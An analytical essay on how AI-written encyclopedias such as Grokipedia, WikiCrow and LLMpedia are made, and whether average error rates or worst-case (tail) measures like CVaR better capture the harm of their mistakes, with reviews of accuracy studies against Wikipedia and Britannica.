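# Average and worst-case accuracy in AI-written encyclopedias, and where their errors go

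## How AI-written reference works are made

An AI-written reference work is an encyclopedia or knowledge base in which a language model drafts most of the text. Before late 2025, these were mainly research projects. Grokipedia, the best-known example, now has over six million entries and a large public readership. An AI-written work may contain fewer errors per entry than human-written ones and still do more harm if more of its errors concern drug doses or the reputations of living people. That risk depends partly on how the work is written, and methods vary considerably.

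A language model is a program that writes text one word or word fragment at a time. It assigns a probability to each possible next piece given the text so far, picks one, adds it and repeats. Developers train the model by running it over an enormous body of text and adjusting billions of internal numbers until its predictions fit what people actually wrote. The model picks up facts in this process, because predicting the word after "the capital of France is" depends on them. It learns the general form of encyclopedia articles far more easily, because that form recurs in every article, while one person's birthplace may appear in only two documents. A model asked for the life of an obscure chemist will therefore give a birthplace, a doctorate and a prize, because chemists' biographies include them, and it will make up plausible details where the training text had none. Developers also train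 models to decline when the answer is uncertain, which helps, but nothing in the word-by-word procedure checks whether a sentence is true.

The result is usually called hallucination. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for confident statements that no existing source or evidence supports. Hallucinated sentences are as fluent as true ones, so readers can't detect them by style. The main remedy is retrieval, in which software looks up documents and adds them to the model's input while it writes.

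### Rewriting an existing encyclopedia: Grokipedia

Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, owns Grokipedia, and the company's language model, Grok, writes it. Musk offered it as a replacement for Wikipedia, which he considers too liberal, but it began largely as a copy. In *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, the journalism professor Bill Adair (2026) reports that Grok copied hundreds of thousands of Wikipedia articles, as Wikipedia's open licence allows, and then added material from elsewhere online. By Musk's account, programmers told Grok to go through Wikipedia's million most popular articles and "add, modify, and delete". Some entries reproduce Wikipedia almost word for word, with a notice crediting it, while others are ones Grok altered or wrote from scratch.

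Beyond that, xAI has not published its method, so outsiders have to infer it from the text. *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) compared the vocabulary of the 1,000 most-edited English Wikipedia articles that also exist on Grokipedia with that of their Grokipedia versions. The similarity score runs from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (the same words in the same proportions) and gives rare words more weight. Grokipedia's entries scored 0.49, while entries on the same subjects that a different model wrote without looking anything up scored 0.26. This is decent but indirect evidence that Grok had Wikipedia's text, or something close to it, in its input, and it covers only famous subjects.

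The entries are also long, averaging 7,376 words in that sample. Wikipedia's article on Adair has about 700 words and Grokipedia's has 5,600. This matters when counting errors, because an entry eight times as long has eight times the room for them.

Grok continues to edit articles after publication. Logged-in readers can propose changes through a form, and Grok approves or rejects them. Grok also proposes many edits itself. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, collected 225,496 proposed edits on 34,519 pages and traced 57.8% of them to the site's automated systems.

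The site opened on 27 October 2025 as version 0.1, with about 885,000 entries, and version 0.2 followed on 21 November. It had more than 5.6 million entries by early 2026 and, according to its landing page, six million by August. Musk's description of the method covers the first million at most, and xAI has not explained how Grok produced the rest. Updates stopped in late April 2026 and resumed in September, and version 0.3 came out on 30 September. That version mostly changed the design. IT之家's *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, lists a new logo, a home page with featured and most-read entries, and a fuller page of recent edits, while the entries themselves looked much as before. The site remains online, though Adair, writing in November, found its articles often out of date.

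### Retrieving and summarising research papers: WikiCrow

FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco, built WikiCrow to write about human genes and fill a gap in Wikipedia's coverage. Humans have roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes, and FutureHouse's *WikiCrow*, the announcement of the first version, reported that 15,616 of them had no Wikipedia article or only a stub.

The version that Skarlinski and colleagues tested runs on an agent called PaperQA2. An agent is a language model that can call software tools and choose which to call next. To write about a gene's function, for example, the agent turns the question into a keyword search and gathers candidate papers. Software converts the papers to plain text, cuts them into passages and ranks the passages by their similarity to the question. A language model then summarises what each of the top 30 or so says about the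 question and grades its relevance, which removes most of the irrelevant text before drafting starts. The agent can also follow citations from a useful paper to related ones, or search again in different words. Finally, a model drafts the passage from the best summaries, with citations.

WikiCrow repeats this for the gene's structure, function, interactions and clinical significance. Another model call writes an overview, and a short script joins the pieces. Skarlinski and colleagues generated 240 articles this way, choosing genes that already had proper Wikipedia articles so they could compare the two. The generated articles averaged 1,219 words, and each took about eight minutes and cost $4.48 on average.

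Even with retrieval, accuracy depends on the model. On a test of questions about recent biology papers, Skarlinski and colleagues found that the summarising step raised accuracy considerably when a strong model did it. With weaker models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo, the results were worse than with no summaries. Those models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones are probably good enough to avoid this problem. Even so, if the search misses the one relevant paper, or a summary garbles it, the final draft will cite a real source for something that source does not support.

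Rodriques (2023), in *PaperQA2*, promised articles on all 20,000 genes within weeks, with the 240 as a preview. (The page carries an older date than the system it announces.)

### Writing from memory alone: LLMpedia

Skarlinski and colleagues expected a model to hallucinate at high rates if asked to write Wikipedia articles without retrieval. Saeed and Razniewski, at TU Dresden, deliberately had models write LLMpedia without retrieval to find out what knowledge a model's parameters contain. When a model has documents in its input, it is hard to tell which statements came from them and which came from training. LLMpedia is therefore a way to measure a model's stored knowledge, and its makers do not offer it as a balanced work of reference.

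The procedure starts with one subject, Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed American military research in the Second World War. The model proposes a few section headings for the subject and writes an article to fit them, marking names and terms as links, as a Wikipedia author would. The linked names and terms become the next subjects, and the links in their articles supply the following round.

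Most links never become entries; in the largest run, 70 million link mentions yielded about 1.06 million new subjects. Software first merges spelling variants such as "U.S." and "US". The model then discards terms too generic to deserve an article, such as "engineer", but keeps specific ones such as "Office of Scientific Research and Development". The last step finds subjects with similar meanings and compares the opening words of their articles. It merges Deutschland with Germany but keeps Apple the company separate from the fruit. Two places that both appear simply as "Dresden" still end up as one entry, a fault that Saeed and Razniewski acknowledge. This is conflation, the merging of two people or things that share a name.

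That run used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and produced 1,008,947 articles. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, two models with downloadable weights, wrote about 120,000 each, and smaller runs on chosen topics bring the total to about 1.3 million. When Saeed and Razniewski compared the first 120,000 subjects from each model, only 7.3% of the combined subjects appeared in all three sets. So, apart from famous subjects, which subjects get an entry depends largely on the model.

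The method is cheap. Generation cost about $3,500, which would buy some 780 articles at WikiCrow's price. Part of the saving comes from omitting steps in the large runs. Each article is a single unrevised draft, and Saeed and Razniewski dropped an optional step in which the model first lists the facts it will use and its confidence in each, because the step added about a third to the cost.

### Translation: BaiduWiki

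A fourth method is to use AI to translate an encyclopedia written by people. On 30 January 2026 the Chinese search company Baidu launched BaiduWiki in English, French, Spanish, Russian and Japanese, with about a million entries. AI tools, including Baidu's own model ERNIE, translated them from Baidu Baike, a Chinese encyclopedia of over 30 million articles written by registered users. Any error in the Chinese original can carry over into all five languages, and the translation may add new ones. BaiduWiki is AI-written only in a loose sense, since people selected most of the facts.

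### How people make an entry

Anyone may edit Wikipedia, whatever their expertise. An article typically starts as one volunteer's draft, which a more experienced editor may need to approve if the volunteer is fairly new. Others then correct and extend it, and argue over disputed points on the article's public "talk" page. The site's rules require a published source for any statement that someone is likely to challenge, and they are stricter for statements about living people and medicine. Every change stays in a public history with the name or IP address of whoever made it.

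Reeves and Simperl (2025), in *Machines in the Margins*, report that bots make as many as 16.5% of the edits to English Wikipedia, mostly repairs and housekeeping. In some smaller editions, bots also write whole articles, including more than half of those in the Vietnamese and Serbo-Croatian editions. Wikipedia's policy at the time of their review strongly discouraged using language models to write article text. A weakness of the human system is that volunteers are few and choose what they work on. Reeves and Simperl cite a finding that over half of Wikipedia's articles never improve in quality after they are created.

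At an expert-edited encyclopedia such as *Britannica*, editors decide which subjects deserve an entry and how long it should be, then commission a specialist to write it. Staff check the facts and edit the prose, and many entries carry the author's name. This process is slow and expensive, and such encyclopedias have far fewer entries than English Wikipedia's seven million.

Where errors fall depends partly on whether a system gives some entries more care than others. A commissioning editor can send the article on a poison to a toxicologist and have it checked twice. Wikipedia has stricter rules for some subjects, and many people watch its popular pages. LLMpedia applies one procedure to every subject, so an entry on a medicine gets the same single draft as an entry on a minor railway station. WikiCrow also uses the same procedure for a gene that causes a fatal disease as for one with no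 known medical role. xAI has not disclosed whether Grok treats sensitive entries differently while drafting them.

### Claims and verdicts

Researchers usually compare works like these by counting claims, which are single statements that a checker can test separately. Whole entries are too coarse a unit, since almost any long article has a mistake somewhere, and even a sentence can be half right. For example, this invented sentence contains four claims and a planted mistake: "Vannevar Bush was born in Everett, Massachusetts, in 1892, studied at Tufts University and learned chess there." Suppose the checker's evidence is a reliable biography that never mentions chess.

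| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bush was born in Everett, Massachusetts | supported | the biography confirms it |
| Bush was born in 1892 | refuted | the biography gives 1890 |
| Bush studied at Tufts University | supported | the biography confirms it |
| Bush learned chess at Tufts | unverifiable | the biography does not settle it |

An "unverifiable" claim (Saeed and Razniewski write "insufficient") may still be true. Bush, for example, may well have learned chess at Tufts. The verdict depends on the available evidence as much as on the claim, so a better library would turn some unverifiable claims into supported or refuted ones.

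The verdicts yield two summary figures. The true rate is the number of supported claims divided by all claims, here two out of four, or 50%. Precision, as Saeed and Razniewski define it, is the number of supported claims divided by the total of supported and refuted claims, here two out of three, or 67%. Because precision leaves out unverifiable claims, an entry with many of them can have high precision and a low true rate.

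Studies also define precision differently. For WikiCrow, human experts classified each statement as supported by its citation, not supported by its citation, or uncited. Precision is the share of cited statements that are supported, so a true statement with the wrong footnote counts as a failure. Precision figures based on different definitions cannot be compared without adjustment.

In LLMpedia's evaluation, another language model extracts up to ten claims from an article, each naming its subject and stating one thing. Software then fetches evidence using only the subject's name, so that the article's wording cannot influence the search, and the checking model gives each claim a verdict. Saeed and Razniewski compute the verdict rates for each article and average them across articles. Ten claims are a small sample of an 885-word entry, the average length in the GPT-5-mini set, and an error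 outside those ten doesn't affect the score. Among the claims checked, a wrong middle name counts as much as a wrong drug dose.

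## How a work can be better on average and worse where it matters

The average accuracy of a reference work depends on what the checker averages over. The checker can pool all the claims and take the share that are correct, which gives long entries more weight. The checker can also score each entry separately and take the mean, so that the entry on a village counts as much as the entry on France. Weighting each entry's score by its page views comes closest to the accuracy a typical reader encounters.

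These averages can rank two works differently. Suppose two works each have a 90-claim entry on France and a 10-claim entry on a village. Work A has nine wrong claims, all in the France entry, and Work B has five, all in the village entry. In both works, the France entry gets 19 of every 20 page views.

| Average taken over | Work A | Work B |
|---|---|---|
| claims | 91% | 95% |
| entries | 95% | 75% |
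| page views | 90.5% | 97.5% |

Work B scores higher by claims and by page views, while Work A scores higher by entries. The page-view result depends on what people read. If the entry on France received only four-fifths of views, Work A would score higher by page views too, 92% to 90%.

Statisticians call the pooled version micro-averaging and the item-by-item version macro-averaging. *Statistical Topic Models for Multi-Label Document Classification* (2011) describes the same effect in software that labels documents. Most labels are rare, but a program that does badly on them can still have a fairly good micro-average because the common labels dominate it. The LLMpedia rates are macro-averages, but pooling the claims would probably give much the same figure because Saeed and Razniewski check at most ten claims per article.

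Page views are very uneven. The data in *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia* (2020) cover a third of the page loads on English Wikipedia over four weeks. Scaled up to all page loads, they suggest that about 83% of the articles anyone opened had fewer than 300 loads in that time. Average accuracy across entries therefore mostly reflects pages that few people open.

### Four meanings of "the tail"

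None of these averages shows much about the worst cases, which researchers often call the tail, after the end of a graph where a few extreme values trail off. People use the word for at least four different things, and they often quote evidence about one as if it were about another.

An error about an obscure subject can matter less than one about a familiar subject. In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey of the research, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) use "long-tail knowledge" for information that appears rarely in training text, such as rare names, specialist fields and languages with little presence online. A wrong opening year for a minor railway station would hurt nobody, but a wrong maximum dose in the entry on paracetamol, a well-known drug, could kill someone. Badhe and colleagues point out that a fact that is rare on the web can be basic in contract law or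 materials science, and they want tests that sort results by importance as well as by frequency.

It can also mean infrequent errors, which can occur on familiar subjects too. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) is a test of 544 prompts that people find easy. Given several tries, the 18 models tested could solve nearly all of them, but their answers were often inconsistent between tries and when a prompt changed slightly. The results are a clear example of occasional errors on familiar material, but they are a poor guide to encyclopedia text because most of the trouble was in basic visual perception.

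Some writers use "worst case" to mean the lowest-quality entries. *Automatic Quality Assessment of Wikipedia Articles* (2023) reports that the two lowest grades, "stub" and "start", make up more than 80% of English Wikipedia's content. A two-sentence stub about a moth may be a poor entry but contain no errors, while a long, well-sourced article on a heart drug may be excellent apart from one misplaced decimal point.

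That decimal point falls in the small share of entries where errors do the most harm. Some of these entries are also obscure, such as one on a rare disease. But a finding that models do badly on small villages doesn't show how they do on drug doses.

### Errors, harm and readers

Professional risk analysts usually multiply the probability of an unwanted event by how bad it would be, as *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* explains. For an encyclopedia, the number of readers matters as well:

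total harm = errors × harm per error × readers, worked out for each entry and added up over all entries

"Harm per error" means the average harm each time someone reads the error, and "readers" means the number of times people read it before someone corrects it. More readings usually mean more harm, whether the error mainly harms the person who reads it, as a wrong dose does, or the person it is about, as a false accusation does.

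The first two quantities are difficult to measure because checking an entry's claims doesn't reveal what it leaves out, which can matter more. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested 20 language models and four medical AI tools that retrieve documents, using cases based on questions that doctors had sent to specialists. Other specialists had rated thousands of possible actions by how much harm would follow from taking or omitting them. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order a critical test. The automatic grader often counted an action as omitted if the model had only implied it, so the true share may be lower. Even so, an entry that leaves out a drug's most dangerous interaction could pass every claim check. *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (2026) notes that some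 Wikipedia researchers look for missing information because a count of factual errors is too narrow a measure of quality.

To calculate harm per error, someone has to decide how much worse one mistake is than another. Wu and colleagues weighted mild, moderate and severe harms at 1, 8 and 24. They tried a range of weights and picked the lowest ones that kept the ranking of models stable. That is sensible for a benchmark, but the weights don't measure what patients suffer. An encyclopedia would also need a weight for ruining someone's reputation, and reasonable people will disagree about that by a large factor.

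### A worked example

Suppose two works cover the same 10,000 subjects with entries of equal length, and readers open every entry equally often. Each work has 9,900 ordinary entries, where an error does 1 unit of harm, and 100 high-stakes entries, where an error does 100 units. All the numbers are invented.

| | Human work | AI work |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per ordinary entry | 4 | 2 |
| Errors per high-stakes entry | 1 | 4 |
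| Total errors | 39,700 | 20,200 |
| Errors per entry, on average | 3.97 | 2.02 |
| Harm from ordinary entries | 39,600 | 19,800 |
| Harm from high-stakes entries | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Total harm | 49,600 | 59,800 |

The AI work has about half as many errors but does about 21% more harm. The 2% of its errors that are in high-stakes entries cause 67% of its harm.

A small change would reverse this result. The AI work does 19,800 fewer units of harm than the human work on ordinary entries, which offsets some extra errors on high-stakes ones. The two works tie when the AI work has 2.98 errors per high-stakes entry, because 19,800 + (100 × 100 × 2.98) = 49,600. Below that rate, the AI work does less harm overall, even if its error rate on high-stakes entries is more than twice the human work's.

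The result depends just as much on the weight of 100. With everything else unchanged, the works tie when a high-stakes error is 66 times as bad as an ordinary one. With the 24-to-1 ratio that Wu and colleagues use for severe and mild harms, the AI work does much less harm, 29,400 units against 42,000. At that ratio, the human work would do less harm only if high-stakes entries had more than 2.75 times as many readers as ordinary ones. So a work can be better on average and still do more total harm, but whether a real one does depends on numbers that are mostly guesses at present.

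An ordinary average shows this reversal without a separate statistic for the worst errors, provided it weights errors by harm. Average harm per entry is 4.96 in the human work and 5.98 in the AI work. The mistake was to count a wrong middle name and a wrong drug dose as one error each.

### The worst 1% of entries

Measures designed for the tail come mostly from finance. They can be applied here by sorting the entries from least to most harmful. The 99% quantile is the level of harm that separates the worst 1% of entries from the rest. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the mean harm of that worst 1%. With 10,000 entries, CVaR is the mean harm of the worst 100, and the quantile is roughly the harm of the mildest of those 100.

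Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, explain why the mean of the worst cases (expected shortfall, also called CVaR) is a better measure than the quantile, which banks mostly used at the time. The quantile is the smallest loss among the worst cases and stays the same however large the other losses are, so two investments can have the same quantile and very different risks. To handle ties, Acerbi and Tasche average exactly the chosen number of cases rather than every case that reaches the cut-off, which matters for an encyclopedia because thousands of entries may have the same score.

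In the worked example, the CVaR of the worst 1% is 100 for the human work and 400 for the AI work. Each quantile equals the CVaR here because all high-stakes entries in a given work have the same number of errors. If the AI work's 400 high-stakes errors were instead spread unevenly, with one error in each of 50 entries and seven in each of the other 50, the mildest of the worst 100 entries would do 100 units of harm, as in the human work, but the CVaR would still be 400. Someone comparing quantiles would conclude that the two tails were equally bad. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) gives the same reason for preferring CVaR for harmful model outputs.

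Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) argue in *SHARP* that CVaR reveals large differences between models in the tail that a harm-weighted average hides, but their own table gives this little support. They gave 901 socially sensitive prompts to 11 language models, had three models grade the answers for harm, and compared each model's mean score with its CVaR, the mean of its worst 5%. The two measures rank the models identically except for one pair of neighbours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a slightly lower mean than Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.449 against 0.463) and a slightly worse tail (3.78 against 3.50). Abhishek and colleagues say that some neighbouring models are statistically indistinguishable, so even this swap may be noise. The ratio between the highest and lowest scores is also larger for the means (about 14) than for the tails (about 5).

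This is only one test, and it wasn't of encyclopedias, but it suggests that once errors have sensible weights, the average and the tail will often agree. They can still disagree in principle. Two works of 10,000 entries could each do 59,800 units of harm, with the harm spread evenly in one and about two thirds of it concentrated in 100 entries in the other. Their averages would be equal, but their CVaRs would be 5.98 and 400.

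### When a weighted average is not enough

Whether that difference in concentration matters depends partly on whether the harm can be undone. An editor can correct the date of a battle, and a reader who learned the wrong one has suffered little harm, but a correction can't help a patient who has already taken a fatal dose. Giving fatal errors a large weight accounts for much of this difference, though some people think no weight is quite enough. *Risk Ethics* describes the standard calculation, in which a 1 in 10 chance of killing someone is five times as bad as a 1 in 50 chance. Many people want to put more effort into preventing very large disasters than this kind of calculation would justify, and precautionary principles turn that attitude into policy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* includes the best-known version, from the 1992 Rio conference on the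 environment, which holds that where there is a threat of "serious or irreversible damage", scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures. For a reference work, that would mean checking drug doses now, before anyone knows how many deaths the errors cause. It wouldn't mean removing every entry with a conceivable risk, since the principle covers only cost-effective measures.

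Another reason is that a total lets small benefits to many readers cancel a grave harm to one person, who may never have used the encyclopedia. Philosophers disagree about whether that is acceptable. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, defends a middle position. He argues that we ought to save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death, but that we ought to save one person from death rather than save any number of people from a very minor harm. Kowalczyk (2024), in *A new puzzle for limited aggregation*, summarises this family of views as minimising total harm only when the harms are close enough in size. Brown (2019), in *Is close enough good enough?*, examines the same idea under the name "Close Enough View".

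This view changes the answer to the worked example in some cases. If a high-stakes error does only 50 units of harm, the AI work does less harm in total, 39,800 units against 44,600 for the human work, because it avoids so many trivial mistakes. But if the high-stakes errors are deaths and the trivial ones are wrong opening dates for railway stations, then under Voorhoeve's principle the dates would not count against the deaths, and the human work would still be better. A better estimate of the weights won't resolve this disagreement, because it is about values.

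CVaR only roughly captures this concern, because it ranks entries, while the philosophers compare people. An entry that mildly annoys a million readers could score the same as one that ruins a single person's life.

### Errors that one model repeats

The strongest statistical reason to measure worst-case accuracy separately is that one model may write the whole encyclopedia and repeat the same mistake throughout. If it tends to confuse milligrams with micrograms, it may do so in every drug entry. Wikipedia's thousands of editors make different mistakes, though they sometimes copy the same bad source.

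Suppose there are 100 drug entries, each with a 4% chance of a dangerous unit error. If the errors are independent, about four entries will be wrong, and there is only a 0.2% chance of more than ten. If the errors all come from one quirk of the model, there is a 96% chance that no entry is wrong and a 4% chance that all 100 are. The expected number of wrong entries is four in both cases, so average accuracy is the same. But the worst 1% of outcomes average about ten wrong entries when the errors are independent and 100 when they share a cause.

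The CVaR in this case has to average the worst ways the work could have turned out, rather than the worst entries in one finished edition. If that edition happens to be among the lucky 96%, even its worst entries look perfect. The distinction matters most to someone deciding whether to use the same model for the next edition, or for a million more entries.

Most of the evidence on how far models' errors cluster comes from comparing different models' answers to the same questions, which isn't quite the same as measuring clustering. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered incorrectly. In one set of 71 models, the pair chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models,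 the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. Part of this may be because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people would presumably choose the same ones.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Some of this correlation would exist even if the models had nothing in common, because an unexpected event makes every reasonable forecaster wrong in the same direction. Some of the questions may also have leaked into the training data.

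Both results fit the idea that errors have common causes, such as gaps or mistakes in the training text, which would probably affect related entries by one model too. The results also make agreement between two AI systems weaker evidence than it seems, though it is still some evidence. When Wu and colleagues had one model review medical advice from a different model, the outcome was 2.6 percentage points better than when models reviewed their own, so the errors were at least partly independent.

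In a related result from economics, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that when many decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, their decisions can get worse overall even though the algorithm is more accurate for each of them alone. Their main setting is employers choosing among job applicants. Readers of an encyclopedia don't compete with one another as employers do, so the theorem doesn't apply directly, but it is a good reason not to judge a whole system by how well each part does alone.

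### The argument that the average should decide

The case for going by the average is stronger than it may look so far. It has four steps:

1. For most subjects, the alternative to an AI-written entry is a stub or nothing.
2. Having no entry does harm too, because people then guess or rely on something worse.
3. It makes sense to add up harms and benefits of different sizes, to different people.
4. So the better work is the one that leaves readers better off in total, even if some of its entries are worse.

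There is good evidence that human-written coverage is thin. Most Wikipedia articles are stubs or starts, Wikipedia has little or nothing on most human genes, and 43% of LLMpedia's subjects have no Wikipedia article. Even popular articles can be weak. GroupLens' *Wasted Effort and Missed Opportunities* (2015) estimated that over 40% of Wikipedia's page views went to articles that would be significantly better if editors worked on what people read. The article on weddings, for example, had thousands of readers a day but had carried a notice asking for more sources for four years.

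Wu and colleagues included a "Do Nothing" option in their medical test. It had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, against 2.9% to 24.6% for the AI systems. They ask critics, "compared with what?" But a doctor had already decided to ask for help in these cases, so doing nothing was bound to score badly. People who look something up in an encyclopedia often need an answer less, or have a better place to find it.

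RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* makes a similar case for self-driving cars. It estimates that introducing the cars when they are merely better than human drivers, rather than waiting until they are nearly perfect, could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. Because the estimate compares lives saved with lives lost, it supports adding up harm, but not counting errors as if they were all equal.

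The argument for the average is weakest in its claim that the alternative is a stub or nothing. That is true of villages and moths, but much less true of common medicines, which have official leaflets and usually a human-written article. The average combines large gains on neglected subjects with losses on subjects that people already cover properly, and a publisher can take the gains without the losses. In the worked example, it could use the AI work for the 9,900 ordinary entries and the human work for the 100 high-stakes ones, which would bring total harm to 29,800, far below either work alone. The argument is therefore a good reason to publish AI-written entries where there is nothing else, but not to replace better human-written ones. The choice is harder for a rare disease with no decent article, because the subject is high-stakes and the alternative may be nothing.

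### The argument that the tail should decide

People who would go by the tail start from the same facts about harm and add some about readers:

1. A small share of entries causes most of the serious harm.
2. Readers can't tell which entries contain the dangerous errors, and a good record elsewhere makes them check less.
3. Some of the harm is permanent and falls on people who gain little from the rest of the work.
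4. Small benefits to many readers do not make up for harm of that kind.
5. So the better work is the one whose worst entries do the least harm.

Wu and colleagues warn that high accuracy can make errors more dangerous through automation bias, the tendency to accept what a usually reliable machine produces. An incomplete answer from a trusted system looks just like a complete one. If they are right, the harm per error goes up as errors become rarer. A work with half as many errors could do just as much harm if each error were twice as likely to get past the reader. Wu and colleagues take this effect from earlier research and did not measure its size for medical advice, let alone for encyclopedias, so it could be anything from a minor correction to a reason to distrust every comparison of error counts.

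Judging an encyclopedia only by its worst 1% ignores the other 99%. An encyclopedia with no entries gets a perfect score if only printed errors count, but if missing information also counts, it may do very badly, as "Do Nothing" did in the medical test. The claim that small benefits can't make up for grave harm is also hard to apply to risks. Almost any useful medical entry has some small chance of contributing to a death. If no amount of ordinary benefit could justify that chance, nobody could publish medical information, with or without AI.

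A more workable version limits harm in the tail and leaves the rest to other measures. For choosing between models, Abhishek and colleagues propose excluding any model whose CVaR is above a chosen tolerance, then deciding among those left on other grounds. Somebody still has to choose the tolerance, and estimating the tail takes a lot of checking, because a random sample of 200 entries from the worked example would include only about two high-stakes ones.

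A publisher could also apply the limit to particular kinds of entry, using AI freely for railway stations and requiring a human check for medicines. This probably keeps most of the benefit that the argument for the average relies on. But the publisher would need to know in advance which entries are high-stakes, which is fairly easy for medicines and much harder for a village article that happens to name a resident as a murderer.

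## What has been measured of average accuracy

The best-known comparison of two encyclopedias dates from 2005, long before language models could write entries. In *Internet encyclopaedias go head to head*, the journal *Nature* compared the science coverage of Wikipedia, then four years old, with that of *Britannica*'s website. Its news staff chose subjects from a broad range of sciences and sent experts 50 pairs of entries, one from each site, without telling them which was which. Forty-two experts returned usable reviews, and the staff counted the factual errors, omissions and misleading statements that the reviewers had pointed out.

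Wikipedia had 162 errors and Britannica had 123, or about four and three per entry. Each had four serious errors, such as misinterpretations of important concepts. These equal counts are weak evidence that the two have similar rates of serious error, because with so few errors the true rates could plausibly differ by a factor of five in either direction. Detecting even a twofold difference in serious errors would take around 500 pairs of entries.

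One entry also accounted for more than a quarter of the gap in total errors between the two encyclopedias. Michael Gordin, a historian who had written a book on the chemist Dmitry Mendeleev, found 19 errors in Wikipedia's article on Mendeleev and 8 in Britannica's.

Encyclopædia Britannica's *Fatally Flawed* (2006) demanded a retraction from Nature. It complained that Nature had not checked its reviewers' claims, including one reviewer's wrong "correction" to the spelling of the Italian town of Crotone. It also complained that Nature had sent a reviewer only the 350-word introduction to a 6,000-word article on lipids, then counted missing material as omissions. Nature (2006) replied that it had used excerpts from both encyclopedias, that blind reviewers would make mistakes about both, and that Britannica disputed fewer than half of the points raised.

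Nature's reply is mostly convincing on the comparison, but not on the absolute numbers, since unchecked objections inflate both counts. The complaint about excerpts is harder to dismiss, because a reviewer who sees only the introduction misses more of a long article than of a short one, and blinding does not correct for that.

*Nature's Wikipedia and Encyclopedia Britannica Analysis*, a blog post on the same data, reports that subjects with many errors in one encyclopedia tended to have many in the other (a correlation of 0.574), either because some subjects are hard to write about or because some reviewers are strict. Giving both entries to the same expert removes most of the effect of these differences on the comparison. This is probably the best feature of the study, which *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* describes as informal.

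### WikiCrow against Wikipedia

The strongest evidence that an AI-written work can beat a human one is the 2024 test of WikiCrow by Skarlinski and colleagues. WikiCrow's models then included GPT-4-Turbo. The researchers drew 300 genes at random from the 3,639 that had a proper Wikipedia article. They sampled 500 statements from those articles, covering 240 of the genes, and matched each with a WikiCrow statement about the same gene. They removed formatting that would reveal the origin, replaced the references with random numbers and shuffled the statements. Four outside researchers, paid at least $10 a statement, completed 375 gradings.

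| | WikiCrow | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Cited and supported | 83.0% | 61.5% |
| Cited but unsupported | 13.5% | 24.9% |
| Uncited | 3.5% | 13.6% |
| Precision (supported share of cited statements) | 86.1% | 71.2% |
| Reasoning errors | 12 | 26 |
| Attribution errors | 10 | 16 |

For the last two rows, Skarlinski and colleagues themselves sorted the failed statements by cause. A reasoning error is a statement that contradicts its sources, goes beyond them or has no support in any of them. An attribution error is a statement that another source in the article probably supports, or one whose citation is too broad, such as a link to a whole database. The difference in reasoning errors is statistically significant, but the difference in attribution errors could be due to chance.

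These differences are large, but they measure whether citations support the statements, not whether the statements are true. Graders had to fail true statements with the wrong source, as well as any link to a database that left readers to work out the answer themselves. FutureHouse had found in 2023 that human-written gene articles sometimes cite large databases, and thought that accurate statements with missing or wrong citations were probably more common in those articles. So the difference in accuracy is probably smaller than the difference in citation support.

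A WikiCrow article that accurately summarised a mistaken paper would pass a check of its citations and still be wrong. Skarlinski and colleagues used related software to look for contradictions between 93 biology papers and the rest of the literature. It reported an average of 2.34 per paper, and experts agreed with 70% of those they checked, though a contradiction doesn't show which paper is wrong.

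Some evidence suggests that WikiCrow's advantage isn't only a matter of citation style. Skarlinski and colleagues also gave PaperQA2, the agent that WikiCrow runs on, multiple-choice questions about details in recent papers. When it gave an answer, it was right 85.2% of the time, compared with 73.8% for nine people who had or were studying for doctorates in biology or a related science. They had about a week and could use any source except AI tools. Of all the questions, including those declined, PaperQA2 got 66.0% right and the people got 67.7%. The system could evidently find and read papers about as well as a trained scientist, and it was better at declining questions it would have got wrong.

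The grading was noisy, with graders agreeing on 31 of the 40 statements that more than one person graded. Random disagreement tends to hide a difference rather than create one, as long as the graders don't know which work they are reading. They may sometimes have guessed, because WikiCrow cites more sources per claim, and random numbers hide which sources a statement cites but not how many.

A statement could also be several sentences long, and one bad sentence failed the whole statement. If the Wikipedia passages tended to be longer, they had more chances to fail.

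Bayer, in *Article-writing AI is less "prone to reasoning errors (or hallucinations)"...*, reviewed the study for Wikipedia's community newspaper. He pointed out that graders could pass unsupported background material if a biology undergraduate would know it, which is looser than Wikipedia's rules. But this applied to both works, so it probably lowered both failure rates without explaining the gap between them. Bayer also found only 235 articles on the WikiCrow site instead of 240, some apparently without a Wikipedia counterpart, but these discrepancies are too small to matter.

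FutureHouse built and tested the system itself, which is a reason for caution, although it hired outside graders and published their responses. The measured error rate also depends a lot on the test procedure. In 2023 FutureHouse reported that about 9% of WikiCrow's statements were incorrect, while the 2024 test found 13.5% unsupported, even though the system had improved in the meantime. Skarlinski and colleagues put more emphasis on the newer figure because the graders were external and blinded and the sample included statements with several sources.

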